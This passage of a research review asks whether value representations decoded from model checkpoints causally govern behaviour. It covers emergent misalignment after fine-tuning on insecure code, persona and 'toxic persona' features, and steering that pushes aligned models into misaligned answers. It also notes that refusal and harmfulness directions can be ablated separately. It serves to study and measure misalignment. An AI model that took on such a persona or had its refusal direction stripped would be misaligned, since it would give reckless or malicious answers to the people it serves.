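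However, there is no baseline at step 0. If Xun's labels are as easy to read from the prompt as Maruyama and Pace's harmful requests were, a probe on an untrained Pythia model might also reach 0.99, and the early scores would not be evidence of when the model learned the variable.

Xun also reports that internal readability came first in all 11 cases in an analysis of ordering. But of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task, that analysis includes only those whose milestones occurred in the expected order. The probes were also already saturated at the first checkpoint, so no other milestone could have come before readability.

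The strength of Xun's steering is hard to judge. Xun says that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested in the null cells, but doesn't list the strengths, so the upper end of the range is unknown. Xun gives numerical effects only for λ = 1. An edit of length 1 would be 0.1% to 1.2% of the activation norms that Jayabahu measured in Gemma-2-9B, but Xun doesn't report the norms for Pythia.

The measurements also became less precise in larger models. Xun's noise floor, the median size of the effects of random edits, rises from 0.004 logits in the 160M model to 0.029 in the 6.9B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. The largest effect of steering along the probe's direction in the study was 0.016, so every steering effect in the two largest models was smaller than that of a typical random edit. Xun makes the same claim for the 2.8B model, but the noise floor there was 0.012, so an effect of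 0.016 would exceed it.

Five of the 48 cells had z-scores beyond ±2. Chance would produce about two, and would produce five or more about 7% of the time if the cells were independent. Only one of the five z-scores was positive, for the 12B model at step 8,000. That effect was gone by step 16,000, and Xun doesn't treat it as evidence of anything.

The four cells with z-scores below −2 were all at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and all 12 z-scores at those two steps were negative. If the cells were independent and either sign were equally likely, all 12 would have the same sign only about once in 2,000 times. The cells share tasks and neighboring checkpoints, so the real chance is higher, but early steering probably did push the answer scores slightly in the wrong direction. From step 4,000 onward, 21 of the 36 z-scores were positive.

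Those early edits were also the largest relative to the activations' usual component along ŵ. In the 12B model, that component had a typical size of 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end of training, so an edit of length 1 was 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end.

### Why the "write-in" ratio misleads

To explain the null results, Xun argues that the model represents the variable more and more strongly but uses it less and less. The evidence is a ratio called write-in,

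ĉ = e(1)/C

where e(1) is the change in the answer score at λ = 1 and C is the typical size of the activation's component along ŵ. C grew by a factor of up to 57 during training. At the last checkpoint, ĉ was at most 0.11% in the three largest models.

Xun presents ĉ as a percentage, but e(1) is in logits and C is in units of activation length, so ĉ isn't a fraction of anything. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the whole residual stream, including everything that later layers add to it, becomes k times longer. The rescaling before each layer keeps the output the same, but C becomes k times larger and an edit of length 1 has only 1/k of its previous effect. So ĉ falls by a factor of k², even though the model uses the variable exactly as before.

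The two changes cancel in the product e(1)·C. If the output responds linearly to the edit, this product estimates how much the component contributes to the answer score at its usual size. For the final 12B checkpoint, Xun's figures imply an e(1) of about 0.0023 and a product of 0.005 logits. Even if e(1) were as large as the noise floor, the product would be only 0.07 logits.

Xun's data therefore give some evidence that ordinary variation along this direction, at this layer, makes little difference to the final 12B model's answers. This is a narrower conclusion than that steering generally starts to work later than decoding. A much larger edit along the same direction might still steer the model, and the model might use the same information along another direction.

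Xun preregistered the main hypotheses, and the results did not settle whether the onset of control shifts with model size or training time. The lag account is an attempt to explain that result. A replication on two OLMo-2 models pointed the same way, but Xun's preset rules capped its rating at "weak" because it covered fewer than three sizes.

### Correcting errors in word recall

Ravulapalli and Chadha used a larger dose and, in some tests, steered toward the answer they knew was right. Each prompt listed six pairs of words, such as "lock: balance", followed by distracting text and a query like "The task for lock is:". Picking one of the six listed answers at random would be right 16.7% of the time. Pythia-1.4B often chose a wrong answer even when a probe on its activations could identify the right one.

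When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers added a vector that pointed from the model's answer toward the probe's answer. They built it from the probe's weights and made it half as long as the activation. Across seven checkpoints, the share of errors this corrected rose from 1.9% to 66.8%.

A growing correction rate could mean that the model had become easier to steer or that the probe had become better at choosing the target. To help tell these apart, Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the edit toward the probe's target with one toward the true answer and with a random edit of the same length. The table gives the share of errors each edit corrected in a set of saved runs.

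| Model | Step | Errors | Toward the true answer | Toward the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

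At step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B toward the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while steering toward the probe's answer corrected 56. The two edits are identical when the probe's answer is the true answer, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of the errors, the difference between the two counts. It was therefore right on at most 115 of the 298, or 39%. Steering along directions built from the probe's weights could already control the output at this checkpoint, although the probe usually failed to identify the right answer on the model's errors.

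A rough calculation suggests when each part developed. In separate trials with Pythia-1.4B, the probe identified the right answer on 23% of the model's errors at step 1,000, 23% at step 8,000 and 83% at step 143,000. Multiplying these shares by the success rates for the true answer gives predicted correction rates of 0.6%, 18% and 74%, compared with observed rates of 1%, 19% and 64%.

By this estimate, the first gain came from steering becoming effective, and most of the later gain came from the probe choosing better targets. The calculation combines different trials and assumes that steering works equally well whether or not the probe is right. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not save per-trial results and caution that their totals cannot separate the two causes.

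The jump from 3% to 80% may have occurred because the later layers became more responsive, or because the probe's weights at step 1,000 pointed in poor directions. Choosing the layer separately at each checkpoint could also have contributed.

Successful steering along these directions doesn't show that the model normally uses the paired-word information those directions were meant to capture. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its answer. A vector toward "balance" might therefore just make "balance" more likely as the next word, whatever the prompt had paired it with. Ravulapalli and Chadha likewise say that their controls support an effect specific to the target but don't show that the unedited model uses the same direction.

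Counting only corrected errors also leaves out any correct answers that steering made wrong. When the target came from the probe, steering lowered Pythia-1.4B's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 and raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at step 143,000. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy followed the same pattern, falling from 20.1% to 19.0% at the earlier step and rising from 32.1% to 59.7% at the later one.

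A second implementation compared probe accuracy with the model's own accuracy at every public Pythia-1.4B checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's reached 61%, but the probe did not clearly start improving earlier. The model started improving at an estimated step number about 15% higher (a delay of 0.06 decades), and the confidence interval for the delay included zero. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so the true start of its rise is unknown.

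### Information can reach the output without changing the answer

It is tempting to conclude from such errors that the information was present in the activations but never reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final activation R equal Z, and let the logits for the two answers be

S = (0, Z − 2)

The second logit is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The first logit is always higher, so the model always answers 0, which is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R is right every time. The output still contains all the information about Z, because the second logit also identifies Z perfectly. Adding 1.5 to that logit would make every answer correct.

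In the same example, changing R from 0 to 1 raises the second logit by 1 but never changes the answer. A steering experiment that measures logits, like Xun's, would detect this effect, while one that counts corrected answers would not.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also checked whether the final activations of Pythia-1.4B carried information that the logits lacked. They trained one classifier on the activations and another on the logits of the candidate answers, then compared them on the model's errors. At the last checkpoint, the two did about equally well, with accuracies of 14% and 18% and no significant difference in log loss. The classifiers had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test could have missed a small difference. Still, the result does not support the idea that the model discards the right answer at its final step.

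### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of the procedure.

| Study | Direction | Dose | Task | Outcome | When steering begins to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and colleagues | First principal component of differences between scenarios | Factor of 40 at ten layers, not scaled to the norm | Chat replies | ChatGPT's rating of the emotion | About 68% of training for anger |
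| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Difference in averages over the model's own text | 50% of the average norm at one layer (30% for humor) | Continuing text about a character | A language model's rating from 0 to 100 | 0.22% of pretraining, the first checkpoint with a usable vector |
| Xun | Weights of a logistic probe | Length 1 at one layer; other strengths not stated | Contrasts in answer format | Change in a logit margin | No clear onset |
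| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Probe weights for two competing words | 50% of the activation's norm at one layer | Recalling word pairs | Share of errors corrected | Between steps 1,000 and 8,000 toward the true answer |

Two of the studies steered Pythia-6.9B, so their results are the easiest to compare. At its last checkpoint, Xun found no significant effect (z = 0.45), while Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 87% of errors by steering toward the true answer. Both studies found their directions with logistic probes and compared them with random directions. Pythia-6.9B can therefore probably be steered along such directions, and the results may differ because of the dose, task, layer or outcome measured.

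The difference in dose alone could explain the different results. On errors at the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, the median gap between the winning answer and the right one was 1.6 logits. Suppose the activation norm is 100, so that an edit at half the norm has length 50. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, an edit that closes a 1.6-logit gap at length 50 would close only about 0.03 logits at length 1, which is close to Xun's noise floor of 0.029 for the 6.9B model. A direction that corrects half of the errors at the larger dose could therefore appear to have no effect at the smaller one.

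Large edits can also make a model seem to rely on a direction more than it normally does. The persona vectors could steer behavior well at half the activation norm even if ordinary variation along them has little effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't report how much activations normally vary along the vectors, so we can't tell from their results whether this is the case.

The two studies of emotions and traits plausibly got different results because they built their steering vectors differently. In CrystalCoder, prompting could elicit anger well before steering could. In OLMo-3, steering worked at the first checkpoint where prompting produced enough usable text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their OLMo-3 vectors from text in which the model had already expressed the trait. She and colleagues built their CrystalCoder vectors from activations on written scenarios, using a method that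 found no clear direction early in training. A vector built from CrystalCoder's own angry replies might have worked much earlier.

The outcome measures also differ in sensitivity. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered at every generated token, for up to 64 tokens. Each changed word becomes context for the next, so a small initial shift can grow into a clear change in tone. Xun measured a single answer score, with no later text in which an effect could build up.

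Some of the disagreement may also be real, since there may be no single point in training when models become steerable. OLMo-3 was much easier to steer toward evil than toward humor, and the emotions in CrystalCoder became steerable at different times. Cruel and angry characters are common in ordinary text, while recalling one of six new word pairs requires the model to combine information from different parts of a prompt.

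### What would settle the disagreement

The easiest test would be to swap the edit sizes of the two Pythia studies. Researchers could repeat Xun's tasks on Pythia-6.9B with edits from 1% to 50% of the activation norm, and repeat the word-recall task with edits of length 1. If steering worked on all the tasks with the larger edits and on none with the smaller ones, edit size would explain most of the conflict between the studies. If steering still had no effect on Xun's tasks at 50%, the task or the steering direction would be a better explanation.

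A similar swap of steering vectors on CrystalCoder could test why steering toward anger starts to work so late. At each checkpoint, researchers would steer with the original principal component and then with the difference between the model's average activations on its own angry and calm text, using the same doses relative to the norm. If only the new vector worked early, the late onset would be due to how She and colleagues found their direction. If neither worked until about 68% of training, a change in the model would be a more likely explanation.

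Neither test would show whether a value can be decoded before it can be used for steering. To find out, researchers would need to measure decoding and steering for the same value at the same checkpoints, starting from step 0. They could use OLMo-3, with harmful and harmless requests matched as closely as possible in sentence structure and vocabulary. At each checkpoint, they would compare three directions: one from a logistic probe, the difference between average activations for the two kinds of request, and one optimized for its effect on the output. Measuring both logits and written responses would show whether the result depends on which one is measured.

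The experiment should also include patching along each direction, so that some edits stay within the range of values the model produces by itself. Suppose the probe beat its step-0 baseline on new material at one checkpoint, but none of the three directions had an effect until a much later checkpoint, even when the earlier tests used the doses that worked later. That would be good evidence of a lag between decoding and causal effect. If large steering edits worked as soon as the probe did but patching had no effect until later, the lag would instead be between when the model can be steered along a direction and when it ordinarily uses that direction.

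## What would show that a value governs the model's own choices?

Steering can make a model misbehave even if it doesn't do so otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct open-ended questions and had a second model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and the judge rated it very low for alignment. Without steering, no answers were misaligned. Nadaf then added a vector representing a dangerously reckless speaker to the model's activations. As the strength of the steering increased, the share of misaligned answers rose to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

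In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models and got misalignment rates of up to 62% from aligned models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model has to represent such characters to predict stories about them, so being able to steer it toward cruelty doesn't show that it is cruel.

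### What governing a choice requires

Evidence that a value governs a model's choices starts with the choices the model makes when no one has edited its activations. If the value is harm avoidance, the model should refuse more often as the harm from helping gets worse. Its refusals should also change when a researcher ablates the direction for harm, or patches in the level that direction has on another ordinary input. Both results should hold in situations that weren't used to find the direction. For example, a researcher might find the direction with dangerous requests and test it on a business decision in which one option hurts customers. The results should also hold when something else, such as a reward for finishing the task, favors the harmful option.

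The pattern of changes matters as much as their size. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

σ(2x − y), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here x is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and y is the reward offered for complying. The table shows the effect of two edits when y is 1.

| Edit | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
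| None | 73% | 27% | 2 |
| Fix the harm signal at its average, x = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lower every refusal logit by 1 | 50% | 12% | 2 |

Both edits cut refusals of harmful requests from 73% to 50%. Holding the harm signal constant does so by making the model indifferent to harm. Lowering every logit makes the model more compliant in general, but the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as sharply as before. Testing only harmful requests would not reveal this difference.

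Varying the reward shows how much weight the value has relative to other considerations. The unedited model refuses half of the harmful requests when the reward is 2 and half of the harmless ones when it is 0, so avoiding harm has the same weight as 2 units of reward. When the harm signal is held constant, the model refuses half of each kind of request at a reward of 1, so avoiding harm has no weight.

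### Tests on finished models

*BACH-V* directly tested how steering affects decisions in six open models for ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity and rest. While a model read about an event, the researchers steered it along a value probe's direction. They then measured the probability that it would choose the option that fitted the value. Steering toward the value raised this probability and steering away lowered it, so directions fitted to abstract descriptions of a value can influence concrete decisions.

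The average probability started near 50% because the researchers had dropped the scenarios in which the model already strongly favored one option. Probabilities near 50% are easy to shift. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises one of 98% only to 99.3%. A governing value would be most visible in the dropped scenarios, because the model has a firm preference there.

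The same arithmetic may explain why steering did not change the models' judgments of whether an abstract passage was about a given value. *BACH-V* suggests that abstract values act as stable anchors, but it also reports that these judgments were already polarized, with few passages in between, so an equal push on the logits would hardly have changed them. Comparing abstract and concrete material at matched starting probabilities would help separate the two explanations.

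Some directions that researchers call "value" directions concern value in the reinforcement learning sense, the reward an agent can expect from a given state onward, rather than ethics. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use the word in roughly this sense, for a model's estimate of whether its current approach will succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They computed the axis from the first paragraph after the player has discovered the rule, by taking Qwen3-8B's average activation after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracting the average before it.

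Steering Qwen3-8B toward high value made it more likely to say that its answer to a math problem was correct and less likely to backtrack. It also made the model's code shorter, with fewer comments. These are signs of confidence, which a model could have whether its goal was good or bad.

A further experiment shows how easily a change along this axis could be mistaken for the formation of a preference. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list of options. The copies' average rate of picking the preferred word rose from 27% to 88%. When the researchers placed each option in the model's reply, the reading along the axis was also highest on the preferred word more often, in 36.2% of trials after training compared with 21% before.

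But when Jiang and colleagues steered the original model along the value axis at one of the options in the prompt, the model did not choose that option more often. The selection rate was highest, at about 38%, with almost no steering, and fell as they steered further in either direction. Steering along a different axis, which contrasted paragraphs from before and after the player's first positive feedback, raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. They conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is already doing, not how desirable an option is. Since this experiment steered the original model, and only within the prompt, the axis could still affect a trained model once it has started to answer.

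Even a direction that controls choices may represent something other than the value. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of a user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the formatting tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. These two groupings do not always correlate strongly. Steering along the harmfulness direction can also produce refusals, but the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them.

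A probe fitted to harmful and harmless requests could therefore pick up either direction, depending on the token. Ablating the refusal direction might change what the model does without changing its judgment of harm, much like lowering every refusal logit in the example above.

### Resetting a direction to its earlier level

Tests on a finished model can't show whether a change during training produced its behavior. For that, a researcher needs two checkpoints between which both the representation and the behavior changed. The researcher runs the same text through both and replaces the later model's component along the direction with the earlier model's:

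h′ = h₂ + (v·h₁ − v·h₂)·v

Here h₁ and h₂ are the earlier and later models' activations at the same layer and token, and v is a direction found in the later model. When the later model writes a reply, the earlier model has to process the text written so far, so that both have the same context at each token. The rest of the later model stays unchanged.

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which the two unedited models make some choice, and let r′ be the later model's rate after the reset. The share of the change that disappears is

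share = (r₂ − r′) / (r₂ − r₁)

If the rate rises from 20% to 60% during training and the reset lowers it to 50%, the share of the increase removed is (60 − 50)/(60 − 20), or 25%. The other 75% remains without the change along v at that layer. Resetting random directions by a similar amount shows how much of the 25% any edit of that size would cause.

The share is hard to measure precisely. With 500 independent choices in each condition, the 95% interval for the drop from 60% to 50% is about 4 to 16 percentage points, so the share could be from about 10% to 40%. Using the same situations in every condition narrows the interval. When the behavior barely changes between checkpoints, r₂ − r₁ is close to zero and the share is meaningless.

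The share of the increase that the reset removes also depends on whether it is measured in choice rates or logits. Suppose a model's choice rate in one situation rises from 20% to 99%, and the reset removes half of the increase in the logit. The rate falls only to 83%, so the reset removes 20% of the increase in the rate. When rates are near 0% or 100%, researchers should report the change in logits as well.

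### What can distort the share

A low share may mean that the model has a backup. Suppose training raised two directions, v and w, and either is enough to produce the new behavior. Resetting v alone then changes nothing, since w is still high. If the behavior needs both directions, resetting v removes all of it. Patching in the opposite direction, from the later model into the earlier one, gives the opposite results:

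| What the new behavior needs | Share removed by resetting v in the later model | Share reproduced by raising v in the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Either v or w | 0% | 100% |
| Both v and w | 100% | 0% |

So the shares for separate directions may not add up to 100%. Measuring both kinds of share, and resetting v and w together, can reveal these cases. Later layers may also recompute what the reset removed, as they did in the amnesic probing experiments on BERT.

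Training can also rotate a representation. Suppose harmful requests average 2 along a direction u in the earlier model and 2 along a perpendicular direction v in the later one. The earlier model's average along v is 0, so the reset removes the later model's entire harm signal. The result would suggest that the representation had grown from nothing, even though training had only rotated it. A frozen probe that works at both checkpoints makes such a rotation less likely. In Maruyama and Pace's study, harmfulness directions changed most during the first round of fine-tuning, the stage where many researchers would want to make this comparison.

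One partial remedy is to line up the two models' activations first. The researcher collects activations on neutral text and finds the rotation R that minimizes

Σ ‖h₂ − R·h₁‖²

and then uses v·(R·h₁) as the earlier level. The text should be unrelated to the value, or the rotation may absorb part of the change under study. Activation sizes need checking too, since a change in overall scale would look like a change in the level of the value.

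The reset also misses changes in how later layers use a direction. Suppose the refusal logit is g·a, where a carries the harm label, and training raises g from 0 to 2 without changing a. The model starts to act on its representation of harm, but the reset has no effect because a is the same at both checkpoints. Ablating a at each checkpoint would reveal the change, since it would affect only the later model's refusals.

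### Emergent misalignment

The closest existing work concerns models that become misaligned during fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. A short fine-tune that changes behavior a lot is convenient to study because most of the model's other representations should stay similar.

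Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the representations behind the change. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared the features' average strength on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that ranked highest in this comparison and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to the speech of morally questionable characters.

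Steering toward this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's increase also separated all the misaligned models Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones. These results link a change in representation to a change in behavior, but they don't show how much of the misalignment the feature's increase caused. The researchers steered away from the feature as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering that strongly could suppress misalignment even if the feature's increase had caused only a little of it. Resetting the feature to its level in the original GPT-4o would show how much the increase contributed.

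The paper's other results suggest that one feature isn't the whole cause of the bad behavior. Steering toward the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering toward a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the pattern of bad behavior in any of the fine-tuned models.

The feature could also rise without any measured change in conduct. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature increased substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while misalignment stayed at 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise might be a useful warning, or the evaluation's 44 questions might have missed rare or subtle misconduct. Either way, a monitor that used the feature to measure conduct would have reported a change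 that the evaluation did not find.

According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and others (2025) produced smaller models with the same problem, including 14-billion-parameter models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. Soligo and others (2025) then found a similar direction by a simpler method, taking the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models behave better.

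Nadaf's study comes closest to measuring a share. The persona component described at the start of this section comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains and kept the subspace spanned by the few directions that captured most of the differences. Because the subspace was fixed in advance, Nadaf could not have fitted it to the behavior it was meant to explain.

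In a model made misaligned by training on bad advice, removing this subspace during generation eliminated 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Removing a random subspace eliminated none. The original chat model's misalignment rate was 0%, so 36.0% is also the share of the increase from training that disappeared, although Nadaf set the component to zero rather than to its level before that training. The other 64% might come from other directions, or the edit might have been incomplete. The test covers one model and uses answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would stay reckless when recklessness had a downside for it.

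The persona direction is similar across separate fine-tunes. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found a similarity of 0.90 between the shifts in their activations, versus 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Whether the fine-tunes changed the same components is a separate question, which *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises for attention heads. These heads move information between tokens, and different heads could write to the same direction.

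Nadaf's results also show why tests should measure the answers a model actually writes. The study uses a log-probability margin, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to a prewritten misaligned answer and an aligned one. In 69% of prompt groups, the first training step on insecure code pushed this margin more toward misalignment than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. When the trained models wrote their own answers, the order was, if anything, reversed. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with the educational framing.

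### Intervening during training

Researchers can also edit a model's activations during training. This tests whether the model needs a direction to learn a behavior, rather than whether it needs that direction to produce the behavior once trained.

Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations on every pass through the model during fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace after training reduced misaligned answers by 36%, which suggests that the subspace matters more for forming the tendency than for expressing it later.

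However, the random control was weak. A few random dimensions out of 5,120 normally carry very little of an activation, while the persona subspace may carry a lot, and Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equal amount of the activation. The result still held when Nadaf left the model's general "assistant" direction in place, so damage to that direction does not explain it.

It is also unclear whether the edit stopped bad behavior from spreading or stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all. The model followed the narrow training task 90% of the time without the edit and 0% with it. Nadaf points out that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it isn't an independent measure. But if the model never learned to give reckless advice, that would explain why the bad behavior didn't spread.

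How a training edit works affects its result. Suppose that fitting the training data requires the component along a persona direction, as later layers see it, to reach a level T. If the researcher adds e along the direction during training, the model itself only has to learn

c = T − e

When training ends, the researcher switches off the edit and c remains. Adding e = T during training leaves the model with c = 0, meaning no shift along the direction. Steering away by the same amount, with e = −T, leaves it with c = 2T, twice the shift it would have learned without the edit. If the researcher instead removes the component during training, later layers receive zero whatever the model does, so training gets no signal to raise it.

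Chen and others proposed persona vectors in 2025 to predict and limit shifts in a model's traits. One way to limit a shift is to add the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Persona vectors could predict shifts through correlation alone, but adding one during training gives causal evidence if it prevents the trait better than a random vector does and the model still learns its task.

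Steering in the opposite direction can backfire, as the equation suggests. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a 7-billion-parameter model in which steering away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the model compensating for the subtraction. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

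Editing weights gave different results from editing activations. When Nadaf stopped the weight updates from moving along the persona subspace, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the weights of a finished model, but the same dose of steering was enough to bring misalignment back, and about 97% of the newly extracted persona component lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to remove. These edits transferred the activation directions to the weights in a simple way, and Nadaf found that the result overlapped with the real misalignment direction only about as much as chance would predict. If such an edit fails to change behavior, that is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the representation.

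### Moral training and a single direction

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, studied a change in the other direction, toward better conduct. Singh trained Gemma-2-27B with reinforcement learning on a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or defect. The reward included another model's score for the quality of Gemma's moral reasoning. After training, Gemma chose among four actions in each of 205 short stories that differed from the training game. Each action had a score from 0 to 1, the average of its ratings for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness.

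Singh also tested the model with adversarial prompts that pressed it to behave unethically. These raised the original model's average score by 0.175 but the trained model's by only 0.030. A version trained with random rewards and the same exposure to adversarial prompts did about as badly as the original, so the improvement depended on what the reward measured. These tests cover new situations and outside pressure, and a claim that a value governs the model's choices needs evidence from both.

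To see how much of the change a single direction could reproduce, Singh computed a difference between average activations and added it to the original model at layer 21. In this experiment, the adversarial prompts raised the original model's score by 0.173 without steering and 0.054 with it. The share of the training effect that steering reproduced is

(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 83%

This share comes from raising a direction in the earlier model. As the example with v and w shows, it could be high even if resetting the direction in the trained model changed little. Singh also chose the layer and dose after looking at the data, which tends to inflate the share, though other layers and directions had no effect.

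The average combines very different results. Steering reproduced about 94% of the improvement under four of the five kinds of adversarial prompt but only 29% under the fifth. In that fifth condition, Singh ablated 160 attention heads in the trained model. Removing 25 of them made its choices less ethical, and removing 38 made them more ethical. Much of the trained behavior in this condition must depend on something that steering by a constant amount along one direction does not capture.

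It is also hard to say what the direction represents. It could include any consistent difference between the models on those prompts, such as a tendency to ignore role-play instructions. Moral knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because the trained model's accuracy on a benchmark of moral questions fell from 78% to about 67%. Singh found that the model was giving different answers, not just failing to follow the format. A test of moral knowledge would therefore have shown a decline while the model's choices under pressure were improving.

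### When conduct changes and the representation stays

In an earlier case, a model's behavior changed but the representation behind it remained. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) examined GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. GPT-2 produced less toxic text after DPO, but it still had the parts of its MLP layers that promote toxic words. Lee and colleagues argued that small changes in earlier layers kept the model from activating them. A probe for toxicity could therefore keep working throughout such training while the model's output became less toxic.

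A later reanalysis, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from lower activations in toxic neurons. For each of several models, the researchers took the 256 MLP neurons whose outputs aligned best with a toxicity probe and kept those with a toxic word among the ten tokens closest to their output. They then ran the pre-DPO model with those neurons set to their post-DPO activations. If the lower activations were the main cause, this patch should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity, but it reproduced between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model.

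These neurons make up less than 0.05% of MLP neurons, so even the low figure is a large effect for so few neurons. But at least three quarters of the improvement must depend on changes elsewhere or on how those changes combine with the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues had found a real part of the mechanism, but patching between checkpoints was needed to show how small that part was.

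## Why do most checkpoint studies stop short of causal tests?

Reblitz-Richardson writes that research on moral representations "typically reports probing accuracy and stops there". Xun writes that, to Xun's knowledge, nobody had measured when steering starts to work during training. Neither gives a count of studies, and Xun's claim was out of date because She and colleagues had published their steering results for CrystalCoder in 2025.

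The six studies in the table below track moral, safety or character-related representations over training. They come from a short list of known work and a single preprint search, not a systematic review, so they can't establish what most studies do.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the open project LLM360. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, which gives two points in training for each model. A dash in the table means the item is not among a study's main results.

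| Study | Models and property | Probe | Behavior | Steering | Ablation | Random control for the intervention | Intervened on the checkpoints it measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 360 checkpoints of Amber; five kinds of "trustworthiness" | Yes | Chat model only | Chat model only | – | – | No |
| Reblitz-Richardson | 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 20 of OLMo-3 7B; moral content | Yes | – | – | – (causal tracing at 3 checkpoints) | – | At 2 |
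| Maruyama and Pace | 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B; harmfulness | Yes | – | – | – | – | No |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 pairs of models; moral foundations | Differences in averages | Questionnaire | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| She and colleagues | Checkpoints of CrystalCoder; emotions | Principal components | Chat replies | Yes | – | – | On fine-tuned copies |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B; character traits | – | Written continuations | Yes | – | At 5 checkpoints | Yes |

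Three of the six studies steered the models they had measured, or fine-tuned copies of them, so this sample doesn't support the claim that most studies skip intervention. But none of the six combines a trained probe's curve, a behavioral measure and an intervention with random controls at the same checkpoints. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come closest, but they don't report probe accuracy.

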